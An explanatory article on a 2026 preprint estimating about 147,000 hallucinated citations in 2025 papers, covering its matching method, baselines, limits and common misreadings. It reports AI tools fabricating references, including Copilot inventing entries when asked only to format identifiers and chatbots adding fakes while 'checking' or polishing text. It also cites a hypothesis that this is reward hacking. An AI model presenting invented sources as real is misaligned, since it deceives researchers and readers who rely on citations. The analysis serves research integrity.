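# The estimate of 147,000 nonexistent citations in 2025 research papers: how it was made and how far it can be trusted

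## What the study claims

*LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) estimates that papers from 2025 in four large online repositories contain 146,932 hallucinated citations, which are references that a language model made up. A language model is an AI system, such as the one behind ChatGPT, that produces text by predicting likely continuations. When someone asks it for sources, it sometimes supplies a plausible title, author names and a journal for a work that nobody wrote.

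The researchers collected 111 million references from 2.5 million papers dated 2020 to 2025, searched for the cited titles in databases of scholarly work, and tracked the share they could not find. That share stayed fairly level until OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, then rose in 2023 and climbed fastest from the middle of 2024. The estimate of 147,000 for 2025 is the number of unmatched references above the earlier level, added up across the four repositories, with the last months of the year projected from the trend. By August 2025, the estimated rate of nonexistent citations was between 0.2% and 0.4% of all references in three of the repositories and 1.9% in the fourth, SSRN.

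Zhao and colleagues regard language models as a major cause of the rise, partly because the fields whose authors seem to use the models most also have the highest rates of invented references. They say these references are spread thinly across many papers, that authors with few earlier publications are more likely to cite them, and that most get past repository screening and journal review. They also suggest that court filings, government reports and company documents probably contain more errors of this kind, because those fields have no comparable index to check against. That may well be right, but it is an argument by analogy, since all their data come from scientific papers.

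### The authors and the paper's status

The study has six authors. Zhenyue Zhao, Paul Ginsparg and Yian Yin are in the Department of Information Science at Cornell University, and Toby Stuart and Mathijs De Vaan are at the Haas School of Business at the University of California, Berkeley. Yihe Wang, who contributed equally with Zhao, lists affiliations with the same Cornell department, the sociology department of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), and the computer science department of Tsinghua University in Beijing. Wang did the research while visiting Cornell and UCLA, according to a note on the first page.

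Ginsparg founded arXiv, which supplied the most papers of the four repositories in the study. The group also had 30,981 submissions that arXiv had rejected, so they could compare rejected papers with accepted ones. Four of the six (Ginsparg, De Vaan, Stuart and Yin) had already co-written an article in *Science* in December 2025 on scientific production in the era of language models.

The group posted the paper on arXiv on 8 May 2026 as a preprint, meaning a paper made public before, or without, review by a journal. It appears still to be a preprint in December 2026. The most recent dated evidence is preLights' *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026), a commentary of 13 November on a site where biologists write about preprints they have selected. It gives the May posting date and no journal version. The methods are mainly in a separate file, Zhao, Wang and colleagues' *Supplementary Information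 for LLM hallucinations in the wild*, a copy of which is on Research Square, another preprint platform. The lack of a journal version is no reason to dismiss the estimate, since the supplement describes the procedure in enough detail for outsiders to criticise it, but it would be wrong to cite the figure as a peer-reviewed result.

### Where the references come from

A paper's reference list lets readers find the work that supports a claim. Citations also earn researchers credit, because universities and funders look at how often others cite them. An invented entry gives readers nothing to look up, and if it carries a real person's name, it can credit them with work that does not exist.

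Three of the four repositories in the study hold mainly preprints. The fourth, PubMed Central, is the US National Library of Medicine's full-text archive of life science research. It has begun to accept preprints, but Zhao and colleagues removed those, so their PubMed Central sample consists of papers from peer-reviewed venues.

| Repository | What it holds | Papers in the study | References |
|---|---|---|---|
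| arXiv | Preprints, mostly in physics, mathematics and computer science | 1,465,145 | 44.1 million |
| bioRxiv | Preprints in biology and other life sciences | 261,928 | 21.2 million |
| SSRN | Working papers in the social sciences, law and the humanities | 421,698 | 26.8 million |
| PubMed Central | Journal articles in medicine and the life sciences (random 10% sample) | 374,807 | 19.2 million |

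The difference between the two kinds of repository matters because papers reach them by different routes. In peer review, a journal editor sends a manuscript to specialists, who judge its methods and conclusions and can request changes or recommend rejection. Preprint repositories use moderation, which is a much lighter check. At arXiv, according to the supplement, a moderator may notice something odd in a title or abstract and then open the file to see whether it belongs on the site. Software also flags submissions with unusual features, such as a strange bibliography or text that reads like bullet points, and passes them to a human. No one routinely checks the reference list, and some submissions are posted without any moderator having viewed them.

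Coverage is uneven, and the researchers could not check all of the 111 million references. SSRN does not make its full texts publicly available, so they used reference data from Crossref, a registry of permanent identifiers for publications. Crossref had such data for only 57% of the 738,379 SSRN manuscripts registered there from 2020 to 2025. For PubMed Central, the researchers used only articles whose licences allow reuse, and drew the 10% sample from those to save computing time. They also dropped the 18.2% of all references that had no explicit title, which left about 91 million to check. Fields whose usual citation style omits titles lost the largest share.

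### Three ways a citation can be wrong

People use the phrase "fake citation" for at least three faults. The mildest is citing a real work with wrong details, such as the year, the journal or an author's name. Another is citing a real work, correctly identified, that does not support the claim attached to it. The third is citing a work that does not exist.

In *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025*, Aaron Tay, a librarian at Singapore Management University, calls a citation to a nonexistent work a "ghost reference" and a citation to a real work that does not support the claim "citation unfaithfulness". He adds that a work can exist and still be worthless, for instance because its journal has retracted it or because it came from a paper mill, a business that sells fabricated studies. Ghost references existed before language models, which is one reason Zhao and colleagues measure a rise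 over an earlier level instead of attributing every missing title to AI.

The study counts only nonexistent works, and it judges existence by title. It therefore does not count a reference with a real title but invented authors, or a real article cited for a finding it does not contain. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge both gaps and describe the misuse of real works as more common than invention and harder to detect. They did not measure this misuse, and its extent cannot be inferred from their total.

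The count is also limited to references to scholarly work. The researchers used a language model to filter out other references, and told it to exclude news articles, theses, government and industry reports, datasets and software documents. An invented doctoral thesis or ministry report would therefore not add to the 146,932.

*CiteAnchor* (2026), a paper about a tool for detecting such errors, defines "hallucinated citation" more broadly than Zhao does. The term covers both invented papers and references that mix correct and incorrect details about real ones. Measured on the same papers, the rate should therefore be higher under this definition than under Zhao's.

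It can also be hard to tell whether a reference gets the details of a real work wrong or cites a work that doesn't exist. A feature in Nature (2026) describes a reference that alarmed Guillaume Cabanac, a computer scientist in Toulouse known for hunting fraudulent papers. Its title resembled that of a preprint he had posted in 2021 and never formally published. But the reference gave *Nature* as the journal, and its DOI, the permanent identifier that should lead to a cited work's page, did not lead to his preprint. It could be a garbled citation of the preprint or an invention. In Zhao's study, which compared only titles, the reference would count as real if its title differed from the preprint's by a letter or two, but probably not if it was a loose paraphrase.

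### How readers have misread the figure

Much of the confusion comes from the word "found", because no list of 146,932 fake citations exists. *AI-Generated Fake Citations Undermine Scientific Research Integrity*, an entry in the OECD's monitor of AI incidents, says that researchers from Cornell and UCLA "found over 146,000" of them. AI wrote the entry, and a notice on the page warns readers not to report it as the OECD's official view. The entry also makes two smaller errors. It leaves out Berkeley, where two of the authors work, and it names ChatGPT and Gemini as main sources of the fakes, although Zhao and colleagues did not trace any citation to a particular product.

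Suppose, for example, that in 2022 the search failed to find 3 of every 1,000 references, all of them real works with badly recorded titles or in obscure journals. In 2025 it fails to find 7 of every 1,000. The method attributes the 4 extra failures to language models, but it does not show which 4 of the 7 they are. Zhao and colleagues use "hallucinated citations" to mean this estimated excess, and they do not classify individual references. They could give a journal editor a list of papers with unmatched references, but some of those references would be real. Because 146,932 is an estimate of this kind, its last digits deserve little weight.

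The total includes citations from both preprints and journal articles. In August 2025, the month for which the paper gives a breakdown, journal articles in PubMed Central accounted for about 8,100 of the roughly 12,700 citations in the estimate. The PubMed Central figure is an estimate for all the eligible articles in the archive, of which the researchers examined one in ten. The total counts citations rather than distinct invented works, so two papers that cite the same nonexistent work add two to it. A preprint and its later journal version can likewise each contribute the same fake reference. Zhao and colleagues avoided this overlap when they compared fields by taking each field's papers from one repository, but they describe no such step for the total.

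The monthly rates for each repository are a better guide to how common fake references have become than the 0.13% you get by dividing 146,932 by 111 million. The 146,932 estimate covers only 2025, includes projections for some months, and scales the PubMed Central sample up to the full set. The 111 million references span more than five years, most of them before the steep rise, and include those from only a tenth of the eligible PubMed Central articles.

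Many readers see the estimate alongside the claim that one in 277 papers contains a fabricated reference, which comes from a different study. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) reports that Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues published that figure in a letter to *The Lancet* on 7 May 2026, the day before Zhao's preprint was posted. Topaz and colleagues counted biomedical papers from the first seven weeks of 2026 that had at least one fabricated reference, while Zhao and colleagues counted individual references.

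The two studies are easy to confuse because they appeared a day apart and each covered about 2.5 million papers. The news site Mind Matters, for example, quotes a Phys.org article that correctly calls the 146,900 "estimated", but wrongly introduces it with the words "Another study found the same thing". The Lancet study did find fabricated references, but the other study estimated how many there were. Tay distinguishes the two on a page for his university's library, which lists an estimate of 146,932 across four repositories from Zhao's group and 4,046 fabricated references that Topaz's group identified in PubMed Central.

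## How invented references get into manuscripts

### Writing a reference from memory

A language model predicts text one word or part of a word at a time. Its training text includes many references, nearly all with the same pattern of author, year, title, journal, volume and pages, so the model gets the pattern right almost every time, but the details are harder. Editage, a company that sells editing services to researchers, points out in its guide *What Are AI Hallucinations in Research* that no rule connects a topic to the page numbers of a particular 2019 article. A model working from memory can give those numbers correctly only if it has memorised them, and most papers appear too rarely in the training text for that.

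Models reproduce a paper's details more accurately the more often other papers have cited it, according to 2025 work by Niimi, cited in Rao and Callison-Burch's *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026). When a paper is obscure, or no real paper fits the request, the model still produces likely text with authors, a title and a journal. It never checks the result against a list of works that exist.

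In *The growing problem of hallucinated citations*, the *Nature* feature that reported Cabanac's case, Naddaf and Quill (2026) examine a reference that an AI produced in an experiment. It attributes an article called "Single-session interventions for mental health: Current status and future directions" to J. L. Schleider, M. R. Abel and J. R. Weisz, and places it in the *Annual Review of Clinical Psychology*, volume 18 (2022), pages 351 to 378. No such article exists. But Schleider has published research on single-session interventions for teenagers, Abel and Weisz have both published with Schleider, and some words of the title appear in the titles of their real papers. The volume number is plausible for 2022, and the page range is plausible for that volume. The DOI begins like the journal's other DOIs but does not resolve.

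Each part of the fake reference fits the others. Schleider is a likely author for a paper about single-session interventions, Schleider's usual co-authors are likely to appear next, and "current status and future directions" would suit almost any review article. Readers can tell that the reference is fake only by clicking on the DOI. Specialists may be easier to fool than outsiders because they recognise the names.

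Joe Shockman, who runs the citation-checking company Grounded AI, calls references assembled from pieces of real ones "Frankenstein" citations. Other references are entirely invented, including their authors. 404 Media's *The AI 'Ghosts' Contaminating Academic Publishing* (2026) describes a preprint from Samsung and the University of Warsaw on names that models repeatedly produce when a text calls for an expert. Two of these fictional people, Elena Vasquez and Marcus Chen, appear in hundreds of AI-generated documents as volcano experts, astronauts and academic co-authors.

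A model may supply a reference when it has no suitable one partly because of later training, when developers tune it towards answers that people prefer. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) hypothesizes that this tuning rewards answers that look well supported, and that a fake citation looks just as good as a real one to anyone who doesn't check it. The usual explanation is that models lack the information. Both could be true, since missing information explains why the reference is wrong and the reward would explain why the model offers one anyway.

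The wording of the request also seems to matter. In *Citation Constraints and Reference Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, Davis and Mahmoud (2026) had four systems, including ChatGPT 5.1 and Gemini 3, write 36 academic-style documents. Stricter demands for citations were associated with more invalid or inconsistent references, while prompts without such demands more often led to unsupported claims. Thirty-six documents is a small sample for four systems and several kinds of prompt, but the result is what one would expect if strict demands lead a model to cite beyond what it has memorised.

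### Looking a reference up

A search tool can prevent a model from inventing references by not letting it write them. Tay describes how commercial AI search services for academics do this. The system first searches an index of real papers and gives each result a tag, such as R1 or R2. The model then drafts an answer from those results and puts a tag after each claim. Next, an ordinary program checks that every tag belongs to a paper the search returned, and has the model try again if one does not. Finally, the program fills in the authors, title and journal from the index. The model can still misreport a paper or tag the wrong one, and a fake record in the index would pass the check.

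To see whether the tools live up to this, Tay took 100 references from two of them, Consensus and Undermind, and ran them through an automatic checker. The checker matched 93 with confidence, 14 of those with small errors such as a wrong year, and flagged seven as suspicious. Tay checked the seven by hand and found that each referred to a real work. He also cites two studies from 2024 that found practically no invented references from two similar tools, Elicit and SciSpace. Finding no invented references in a sample of 100 does not prove a rate of zero, since a tool that invented 3% of its references would still pass such a test about one time in twenty. Even so, these tools invent references far less often than chatbots do.

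A chatbot with web search may find the right page and still write the reference itself instead of copying it. Economist Writing Every Day's *Counting Hallucinations by Web-Enabled LLMs* (June 2025) reported that at least a third of the references from OpenAI's GPT-4o were not real, even with search switched on.

In a more controlled test of newer models, Rao and Callison-Burch gave GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash the title and first author of 931 real papers, with web search available, and asked for each paper's entry in BibTeX, a file format for references. The models got 83.6% of the fields (author, year, pages and so on) right, but only 50.9% of the entries were entirely correct. Accuracy depended heavily on how well known the paper was.

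| Share of fields correct | Highly cited papers, 2010–2022 | Rarely cited papers, 2015–2025 | New papers, 2025–2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author | 97.3% | 90.4% | 79.8% |
| Title | 90.6% | 74.4% | 71.6% |
| DOI | 90.0% | 73.0% | 52.2% |
| Page numbers | 93.2% | 74.9% | 41.4% |
| All fields | 92.7% | 82.0% | 65.0% |

A paper's fame affected how accurately the models cited it, which suggests they did not simply copy what they found. All three searched for more than 97% of the new papers, so the problem was how they used the results. GPT-5 skipped the search for 49 papers, nearly all of them famous, and still got 85.1% of the fields right from memory. Rao and Callison-Burch then used a conventional program to fetch the official record for each paper and had the models correct their entries against it. The share of fully correct entries rose to 78.3%.

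These results concern garbled references more than invented ones, because every request named a real paper. The models left 10.1% of fields blank and fabricated only 1.8%. Most title errors were small differences in form, so a title search like the one Zhao and colleagues used would probably still find a match.

### Routes into a manuscript

The most obvious way for a fake reference to enter a paper is for an author to ask a chatbot for sources. One example is the *International Dental Journal* paper that miscited Cabanac's preprint, which was about using ChatGPT to estimate carbon emissions from dental practices. Brett Duane, one of the authors, told Naddaf and Quill that ChatGPT had helped to "identify potentially relevant references" and that the authors had checked them all. He said the reference to Cabanac was a corrupted version of one of the model's suggestions and had slipped in during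 drafting. If so, it was a garbled citation of a real preprint, which is consistent with the journal's later correction citing that preprint. The authors' check must then have either missed the entry or taken place before it was added.

In a more clear-cut case, the *Journal of Medical Ethics* withdrew a paper by an American high-school student in May 2026. *谁的锅？* ("Whose Fault Is It?"; 李 and 梅, 2026), a Chinese article on retractions over fake citations, reports that the journal found the student had used AI to find and understand sources and had not checked the references before submission.

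Invented references can also appear when authors use an AI tool to format a list of real papers. In September 2025 the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) published a commentary on immune structures in the ageing brain, which it retracted in July 2026. The two authors said they had given Microsoft Copilot a list of PubMed identifiers, the numbers that the US index of medical literature assigns to articles, and asked it to format them as references. They did not check the output. 李 and 梅 report that most of the dozen or so published references matched nothing in public databases.

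This task called for a lookup, because each PubMed identifier belongs to exactly one record. The program that Rao and Callison-Burch used returns that record without using a model. To a model working from memory, however, an identifier is close to a random number. The published list suggests that Copilot generated references when it should have retrieved them. If the authors' account is right, they had real articles in mind, so a nonexistent reference does not prove that an author had no source.

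A tool can also introduce invented references when asked to check the list. Retraction Watch's *Springer Nature flags paper with fabricated reference* (2025) describes an article in the *DARU Journal of Pharmaceutical Sciences* in which five of the 17 references do not appear to exist and three more have wrong DOIs or links. One author told Retraction Watch that asking ChatGPT to make sure the references contained no mistakes had "caused issues". Translation software can cause similar errors. Springer Nature's head of research integrity told Naddaf and Quill that some authors had documented such a cause and shown that the rest of their paper was sound.

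Maxim Topaz, who led the *Lancet* study, came to the subject through his own mistake. He told 林 (2026), in *AI催生生物医学科研危机？* ("Is AI Causing a Crisis in Biomedical Research?"), that he was using a chatbot to polish a commentary for a journal. He studies AI and knew that models invent references, so he checked every citation. After several rounds of revision, the journal's editor queried one of them. The chatbot had added a reference to a work that did not exist, and his check had not caught it. He told MedPage Today (2026) that the episode "deeply embarrassed" him. A tool that rewrites a whole document can change the reference list on any pass, so an author has to check the list again after each round of polishing.

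Most of these accounts come from authors explaining an error that someone else had found. A formatting accident is less shameful than citing work they never read, so they have a reason to blame formatting. Topaz's account is more believable than most because he volunteered it, about a paper that had not yet been published. But a handful of cases can show only that a route exists, not how many of the fake references in the literature came through it.

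Invented references can also spread without a language model, when researchers copy them from other papers. Tay looked into a nonexistent work credited to real researchers and found it cited in papers dated 2019 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed. He blames Google Scholar for helping such references spread. When the search engine finds a work only in other papers' reference lists, it can still create an entry for it, and the next researcher may take that entry as evidence that the work exists. It is unclear how often this happens, but Tay reports that in a survey of 97 researchers for *GhostCite*, a 2026 study of citations in computer science, 41.5% said they copied BibTeX entries without checking them.

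Zhao's total counts every citation of an invented work, so it can include citations by authors who copied the reference from another paper and never used a chatbot. The total would then overstate how many authors pasted in a chatbot's output without checking it.

Paper mills are the route with the least evidence. In a passage of their *Lancet* letter that Currier (2026) quotes, Topaz and colleagues list them as one possible origin of fabricated references, along with deliberate misconduct and careless use of AI. Naddaf and Quill say it is unclear how much wholly fabricated papers contribute. Fortune (2026) notes that the great majority of the affected papers in Topaz's data contained only one or two fake references, which looks more like an accident in a genuine paper than like mass production. This is weak evidence, though, because a careful mill could also leave only one or two. Some papers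 contain many more. Tay mentions a Springer Nature article in which 12 of 14 references reportedly did not exist.

### How often models invent references in tests

The best-known figures for how often chatbots invent references come from old models. In 2023 Walters and Wilder had ChatGPT write short literature reviews and then tried to find every work it cited. With GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, 55% of the citations were fake, and with GPT-4 18% were. In 2025 Linardon and colleagues had GPT-4o write six reviews on three mental-health disorders. Nearly 20% of the 176 references were invented, and 45% of the rest contained errors, often in the DOI. Petrova (2025), in *Study finds nearly two-thirds of AI-generated citations are fabricated or contain errors*, adds that errors were more common on less familiar topics. Petrova's headline overstates the result, since the two percentages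 combine to about 56% of all references.

*GhostCite*, by Xu and colleagues, compared 13 models in 2026 and found rates of invented references from 14% to 95%, according to Rao and Callison-Burch. That range is too wide for a typical rate to mean much. The rate depends heavily on the model, the topic and the prompt.

The latest models do much better. Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, repeated 50 well-known experiments, including Walters and Wilder's, on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. GPT-6.1-Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 rarely fabricated citations, though some other models still did. Queen and Zou class the 2023 finding as "expired", meaning that a fifth or less of the original effect remains on the trend across models. For a starting rate of 55%, that is about 11% or lower. They class hallucination on niche subjects as weaker than before but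 still present, and research papers are often about niche subjects.

Models have not improved steadily either. Princeton CITP's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* describes a test of eight generations of the free version of ChatGPT on about 100 legal drafting tasks, in which researchers checked more than 8,000 citations against legal databases. Early GPT-4o models were much better than GPT-3.5, but GPT-5.1 then did significantly worse, inventing 6.57% of its citations. Newer models also put more citations into each document, so they can produce as many fakes as older models even when they invent a smaller share.

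### Why papers contain far fewer

Even 6.57% is far above the 0.2% to 1.9% that Zhao and colleagues estimate for the four repositories, but the two kinds of figure have different denominators. A laboratory test counts only references produced by a model, which has to supply all of them. In a real paper, a model may have supplied only a few references, and most may come from the authors' reading, earlier papers or reference software.

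Authors also remove some of the fake references. Suppose a group of papers has 1,000 references, 50 of them from a chatbot. If the chatbot invented 20% of those 50, the drafts contain ten fakes. If the authors catch seven, three remain, or 0.3% of all the references. These numbers are made up, but none is extreme, and they show how a laboratory rate of 20% can shrink to one like those Zhao and colleagues report. Editors then remove a few more, as one did for Topaz.

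By the same arithmetic, better models may not reduce the number of fake references in papers straight away. If chatbots invent references half as often but authors take twice as many from them, the number of fakes stays the same. It rises if authors also check less carefully because the tool is usually right. Papers also take time to be published after they are written. Nobody writing a 2025 paper could have used the models that did well in Queen and Zou's test in the autumn of 2026, so those results give no reason to lower the estimate for 2025.

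## How the study checks whether a cited work exists

Zhao and colleagues searched for the cited titles in stages. Once a reference matched something, they treated it as real and did not check it again. References without a match went on to a broader, slower search. This suits a collection of 111 million references because a quick search finds most of the works that researchers cite. Later searches can find real works that earlier ones missed, but they can't correct false matches, so a fake reference that happens to match a real title is never counted as nonexistent.

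Four references will show how this works. They are illustrations, not cases from the study:

- "Prospect theory: An anaylsis of decison under risk", a misspelled reference to a famous 1979 article by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky
- a health ministry's report on hospital waiting times
- a real article in a small Indonesian nursing journal, whose title the citing author has translated into English
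- "Exploring the Motivational Role of LLMs in Programming Education", an invented title that Denny, Barbre and colleagues (2026), in *Testing Our Foundations*, found in a 2025 conference paper

### Extracting the references

Many authors on arXiv write in LaTeX, a typesetting system, and submit source files that contain the bibliography as plain text. The researchers got 30.8 million of the 44.1 million arXiv references from these files but had to take the other 13.3 million from PDFs. This is harder because a PDF records where each character is on the page but not which characters form a title. In both cases, they used GROBID, a program that splits a reference into authors, title, year and venue. Most records from the other three repositories were already split. About 8% of the PubMed Central references were not, so the researchers split them with a similar program called AnyStyle.

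Damage at this stage can make a real work look missing. İlter (2026), in *The 17% Gap*, describes titles that lost all their spaces when extracted from PDFs. His checker could not find 939 of the 5,514 references in 50 survey papers about AI, and he attributes 737 of those failures to damaged text. He sorted the failures by a similarity score rather than reading them, so the share is rough, but it shows how badly a checker can perform if it uses PDF text without correcting it.

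Zhao and colleagues tested whether the source of the references mattered by extracting them in three ways from 2,201 arXiv papers that had both kinds of file. For each pair of methods, 85% to 94% of the references found by at least one method were found by both. The test compared whole references and allowed small differences between them, so it provides little evidence of whether the software extracted the title correctly.

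They then dropped the references without titles, because an entry like "Doe J, 2007. Nature" can't be looked up by title. The total therefore excludes any invented references in that style.

### Searching by title

The first search used Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, two large open catalogues of scholarly work. The researchers combined the two in a search index on their own machines so they could look up some 91 million titles without an outside service. According to Tay, Google Scholar creates entries for works known only from other papers' reference lists, but these two catalogues don't appear to, so a fake work is less likely to have a record in them.

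For each title, the search returned the 20 most similar records. The researchers accepted a record as a match if it met any one of three rules:

1. The edit distance between the two titles is at most 3.
2. The longer title begins or ends with the shorter one, and the shorter one has at least ten letters or digits.
3. The indel distance between the titles, divided by their combined length, is at most 0.1.

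Edit distance, also called Levenshtein distance, is the smallest number of single-character changes needed to turn one text into another. The documentation for RapidFuzz, a library for comparing texts, lists the permitted changes as insertions, deletions and substitutions. In the Kahneman and Tversky reference, "anaylsis" has two neighbouring letters swapped, which takes two substitutions to fix. "Decison" lacks an "i", which takes one insertion. The edit distance is therefore 3, just inside the limit.

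Indel distance allows only insertions and deletions, so replacing a letter counts as 2, according to RapidFuzz. The distance here is also 3, because moving the misplaced letter takes a deletion and an insertion (2) and adding the missing "i" takes another insertion (1). The correct title has 51 characters and the misspelled one 50, so the third rule gives 3 ÷ 101, or about 0.03. Titles of this length could differ by ten added or missing characters and still match. The edit-distance rule allows extra differences only in titles shorter than about 30 characters, where a few typos make up a large fraction of the text.

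The rule about beginnings and endings allows a citation to match even if it omits the subtitle. For example, a citation to "Prospect theory" matches because the article's full title begins with those words.

Each rule can also let a fake through. "Gene therapy" and "Cell therapy" are three substitutions apart, so the edit-distance rule counts them as the same title. Changing "rats" to "mice" adds 8 to the indel distance, which the third rule allows in any title of 40 characters or more, so a model could invent a mouse version of a real rat study and the citation would pass. Under the beginnings rule, any invented title that opens with "Deep learning" would match the well-known 2015 *Nature* review of that name, provided the review was among the 20 records the search returned. For a long title that is unlikely, since other records would share more of its words.

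A tolerance of about a tenth is common. *HalluCiteChecker* (2026), a toolkit for detecting fake references, requires a title similarity of 0.9, and so does *GhostCite* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026). *GhostCite* measures similarity slightly differently, by edit distance, and describes the cut-off as roughly a one- or two-word difference in a long title. It reports that only 0.4% of references from published papers scored 0.9 or lower against the closest record found, compared with 50.3% of references written by language models. The cut-off therefore keeps nearly all real references. But 0.4% is also about the rate of fakes that Zhao and colleagues estimate for arXiv, so they need a baseline, the share of references that went unmatched before ChatGPT.

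This first search matched 95.1% of the references. It would match the misspelled "Prospect theory", and the other three examples would probably go on to the next step.

### Sorting the leftovers with a language model

That left 4.9%, or around 4.5 million references. The researchers checked many of them by hand and found two common causes. Some references cited non-academic sources, such as news articles. In others, the software had extracted the title incorrectly, sometimes mistaking the journal's name for the article's title. They used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to deal with both problems.

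They first had the model label each unmatched reference as academic or non-academic, and dropped the non-academic ones. This lowered the unmatched share from 4.9% to 2.33%, so about half of the unmatched references were not the kind the study was about. The ministry's report on waiting times would be dropped at this step and counted as neither real nor fake.

The model then extracted the title again from the full text of each reference still unmatched, where the researchers had that text. Its instructions included set replies for references without a title and for text that was not a reference, such as a footnote comment. The researchers searched the two catalogues again with the new titles, and the unmatched share fell to 1.54%. About a third of the references unmatched before this step had therefore failed because of badly extracted titles.

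Zhao and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to identify what kind of work a reference describes and which words are its title, and the reference usually contains enough information for both tasks. The researchers did not ask the model whether the work exists, which would have been a much broader use of it. They warn that pipelines built on language models can bring a model's biases into the result.

The model can still make mistakes in both directions. If it labels a real government report as academic, the report goes on to the last search and may end up in the unmatched pool. If it labels an invented journal article as non-academic, the fake is left out of the count. The model might also "correct" an invented title to a similar real one it has memorised, which would then match. The researchers give no separate error rate for this step. They checked a sample of references by hand at the end, but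 only unmatched ones, so the check could not reveal fakes that had dropped out earlier.

### Searching Google Scholar

Roughly 1.4 million references reached the last step. Google Scholar covers more obscure publications than the two open catalogues, but it blocks most automated searches, so the researchers queried it through another company's service. They searched for the full reference if they had it, then for the title in quotation marks, and then for the title without them. Zhao and colleagues accepted the work as real in any of these cases:

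- Google Scholar has a record of the work itself, under a title that matches by the rules of the first search.
- It has only a citation record, meaning an entry built from other papers' reference lists, but shows at least three citations to the work.
- The exact title appears in at least three records, whether these are citation records or papers that cite the title.

The study requires three mentions so that an invented reference can't count as evidence of its own existence. Google Scholar reads the reference lists of online papers, so a search for an invented title will find the paper that cites it. One mention is therefore no evidence that the work exists. *HalluCitation Matters* (2026), Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe's study of computational linguistics papers, applies the same logic in its manual checks and counts a cited work as nonexistent if a search returns only the paper that cites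 it. Two mentions would also be weak evidence, because a preprint and its journal version can have the same reference list.

Three mentions do not prove that a work exists either. The nonexistent work that Tay traced to papers dated before ChatGPT had 43 citations in Google Scholar, so it would pass easily. Any other fake that enough authors copy will also pass, and the study will then leave it out of the count for every paper that cites it.

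The threshold can also leave real but rarely cited publications unmatched. If Google Scholar lists the Indonesian nursing article under its original title, the English translation in the reference matches nothing, and the article is counted as unmatched unless three records contain the same translation. Zhao and colleagues found such cases in the PubMed Central data and later address them with a filter on rarely cited venues and with the baseline. They also expect problems with heavily mathematical papers.

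The invented title about programming education should also end up in the pool, and it belongs there. Denny and colleagues found no such work online, and it is not in the conference proceedings that the reference names. Google Scholar would probably find the title only in the paper that cites it. A search today might find it in two papers, because Denny and colleagues print it as an example. A third mention would be enough for the study to count the work as real.

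Zhao and colleagues call their thresholds "necessarily imperfect" and say they chose them to underestimate the problem more often than overestimate it. That is a fair description of the matching rules, since every loose match removes a possible fake from the count. But gaps in the databases inflate the count by leaving real works unmatched, and only the baseline can correct for that.

### Real titles with false authors

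The procedure never compares authors, years or journals. GPTZero, a company that sells software for detecting AI-written text, found a reference with placeholder author names in a paper accepted at NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. The reference credits a real article, "Webvoyager: Building an end-to-end web agent with large multimodal models", to John Doe and Jane Smith. It would pass the first search and count as real.

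References that combine a real title with false authors may be common. Denny and colleagues confirmed by hand that 30 references in computing education papers from 2025 and 2026 were fabricated. In 13 of them, the cited work did not exist. The other 17 gave a real title, but some or all of the author names were false. All 17 would pass a title search, including one whose title, conference and DOI were correct but whose three listed authors were prominent researchers who had not written the paper.

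The proportion of hybrids is probably lower in the literature at large, because Denny and colleagues searched more widely for hybrids than for invented titles. They looked for false authors among references to anything in the digital library of the ACM, a large computing society, but for invented titles only among references that claimed to come from a computing education venue. Zhao and colleagues consider hybrids relatively minor, based on an earlier analysis of arXiv papers by the computer scientist Florian Tramèr. Thirty references from one field are too few to settle the question, but they are a reason to doubt that hybrids are minor.

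Zhao's definition excludes these hybrids. *Phantom References* (Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem, 2026) uses a wider definition that includes substantial mismatches in the author list, and it runs a further web search on cases its databases cannot resolve.

Checking authors automatically produces many false alarms, though. Out of 39,620 references that Denny and colleagues had matched to ACM publications, they ended up with 828 whose authors seemed not to agree with the record. In 229 of these, the error was in the ACM's data. Another 188 were acceptable variants, and 150 cited committee reports, which people cite in many different ways. The author field had real errors in 225, usually a missing name. At the same rate, the roughly 87 million references that Zhao and colleagues matched in their first search would include about 1.8 million author mismatches. Zhao and colleagues could have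 subtracted a baseline from those too, but they report no such estimate.

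## From unmatched references to 146,932

After the Google Scholar search, Zhao and colleagues still had unmatched references, some invented and some real. They did not try to classify them one by one.

Counting every unmatched reference as fake would give too high a figure, as an audit in *Citing Less Critically* (2026) shows. Six language models supplied citations for the same 63,944 passages, and the researchers looked up the titles in Dimensions, a database of research publications. They then checked 100 unmatched titles from each of two models. Of GPT-5.1's 100, 28 were fabricated, 51 were garbled titles of real works, and 21 exactly matched a real work that the first search had missed. Of the older Claude 3.5 Haiku's 100, 73 were fabricated, 24 were garbled, and 3 exactly matched a real work.

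All those references came from a language model. People write most of the entries in an ordinary reference list, so real works should make up a larger share of its unmatched entries. Zhao and colleagues searched more thoroughly, but they still report in their supplement that the pool contains "substantial false positives".

### The level before ChatGPT

They solve this by comparing the pool of unmatched references with those from before November 2022, when hardly anyone used a language model to write references. They assume that those earlier ones have other causes. If the search keeps failing on real works at the same rate, any rise above the earlier level must have a new cause.

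They calculated the unmatched share for each month, counting only academic references with a title. On arXiv it was between 0.2% and 0.3% before ChatGPT, judging by the supplement's graph. The level varies a good deal between repositories, so each needs its own baseline. The scale of the SSRN graph starts at 0.5%, while the bioRxiv scale stops at 0.35%.

Epidemiologists use the same reasoning to estimate excess mortality. They compare the number of deaths during a pandemic with the number expected without it, and do not need to know what any one person died of. Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2024) applied this reasoning to words in *Delving into ChatGPT usage in academic writing through excess vocabulary*. For example, the share of biomedical abstracts containing "potential" was 4.5 percentage points higher in 2024 than expected from the earlier trend. They concluded that at least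 4.5% of abstracts had been processed with a language model, though they could not identify which ones.

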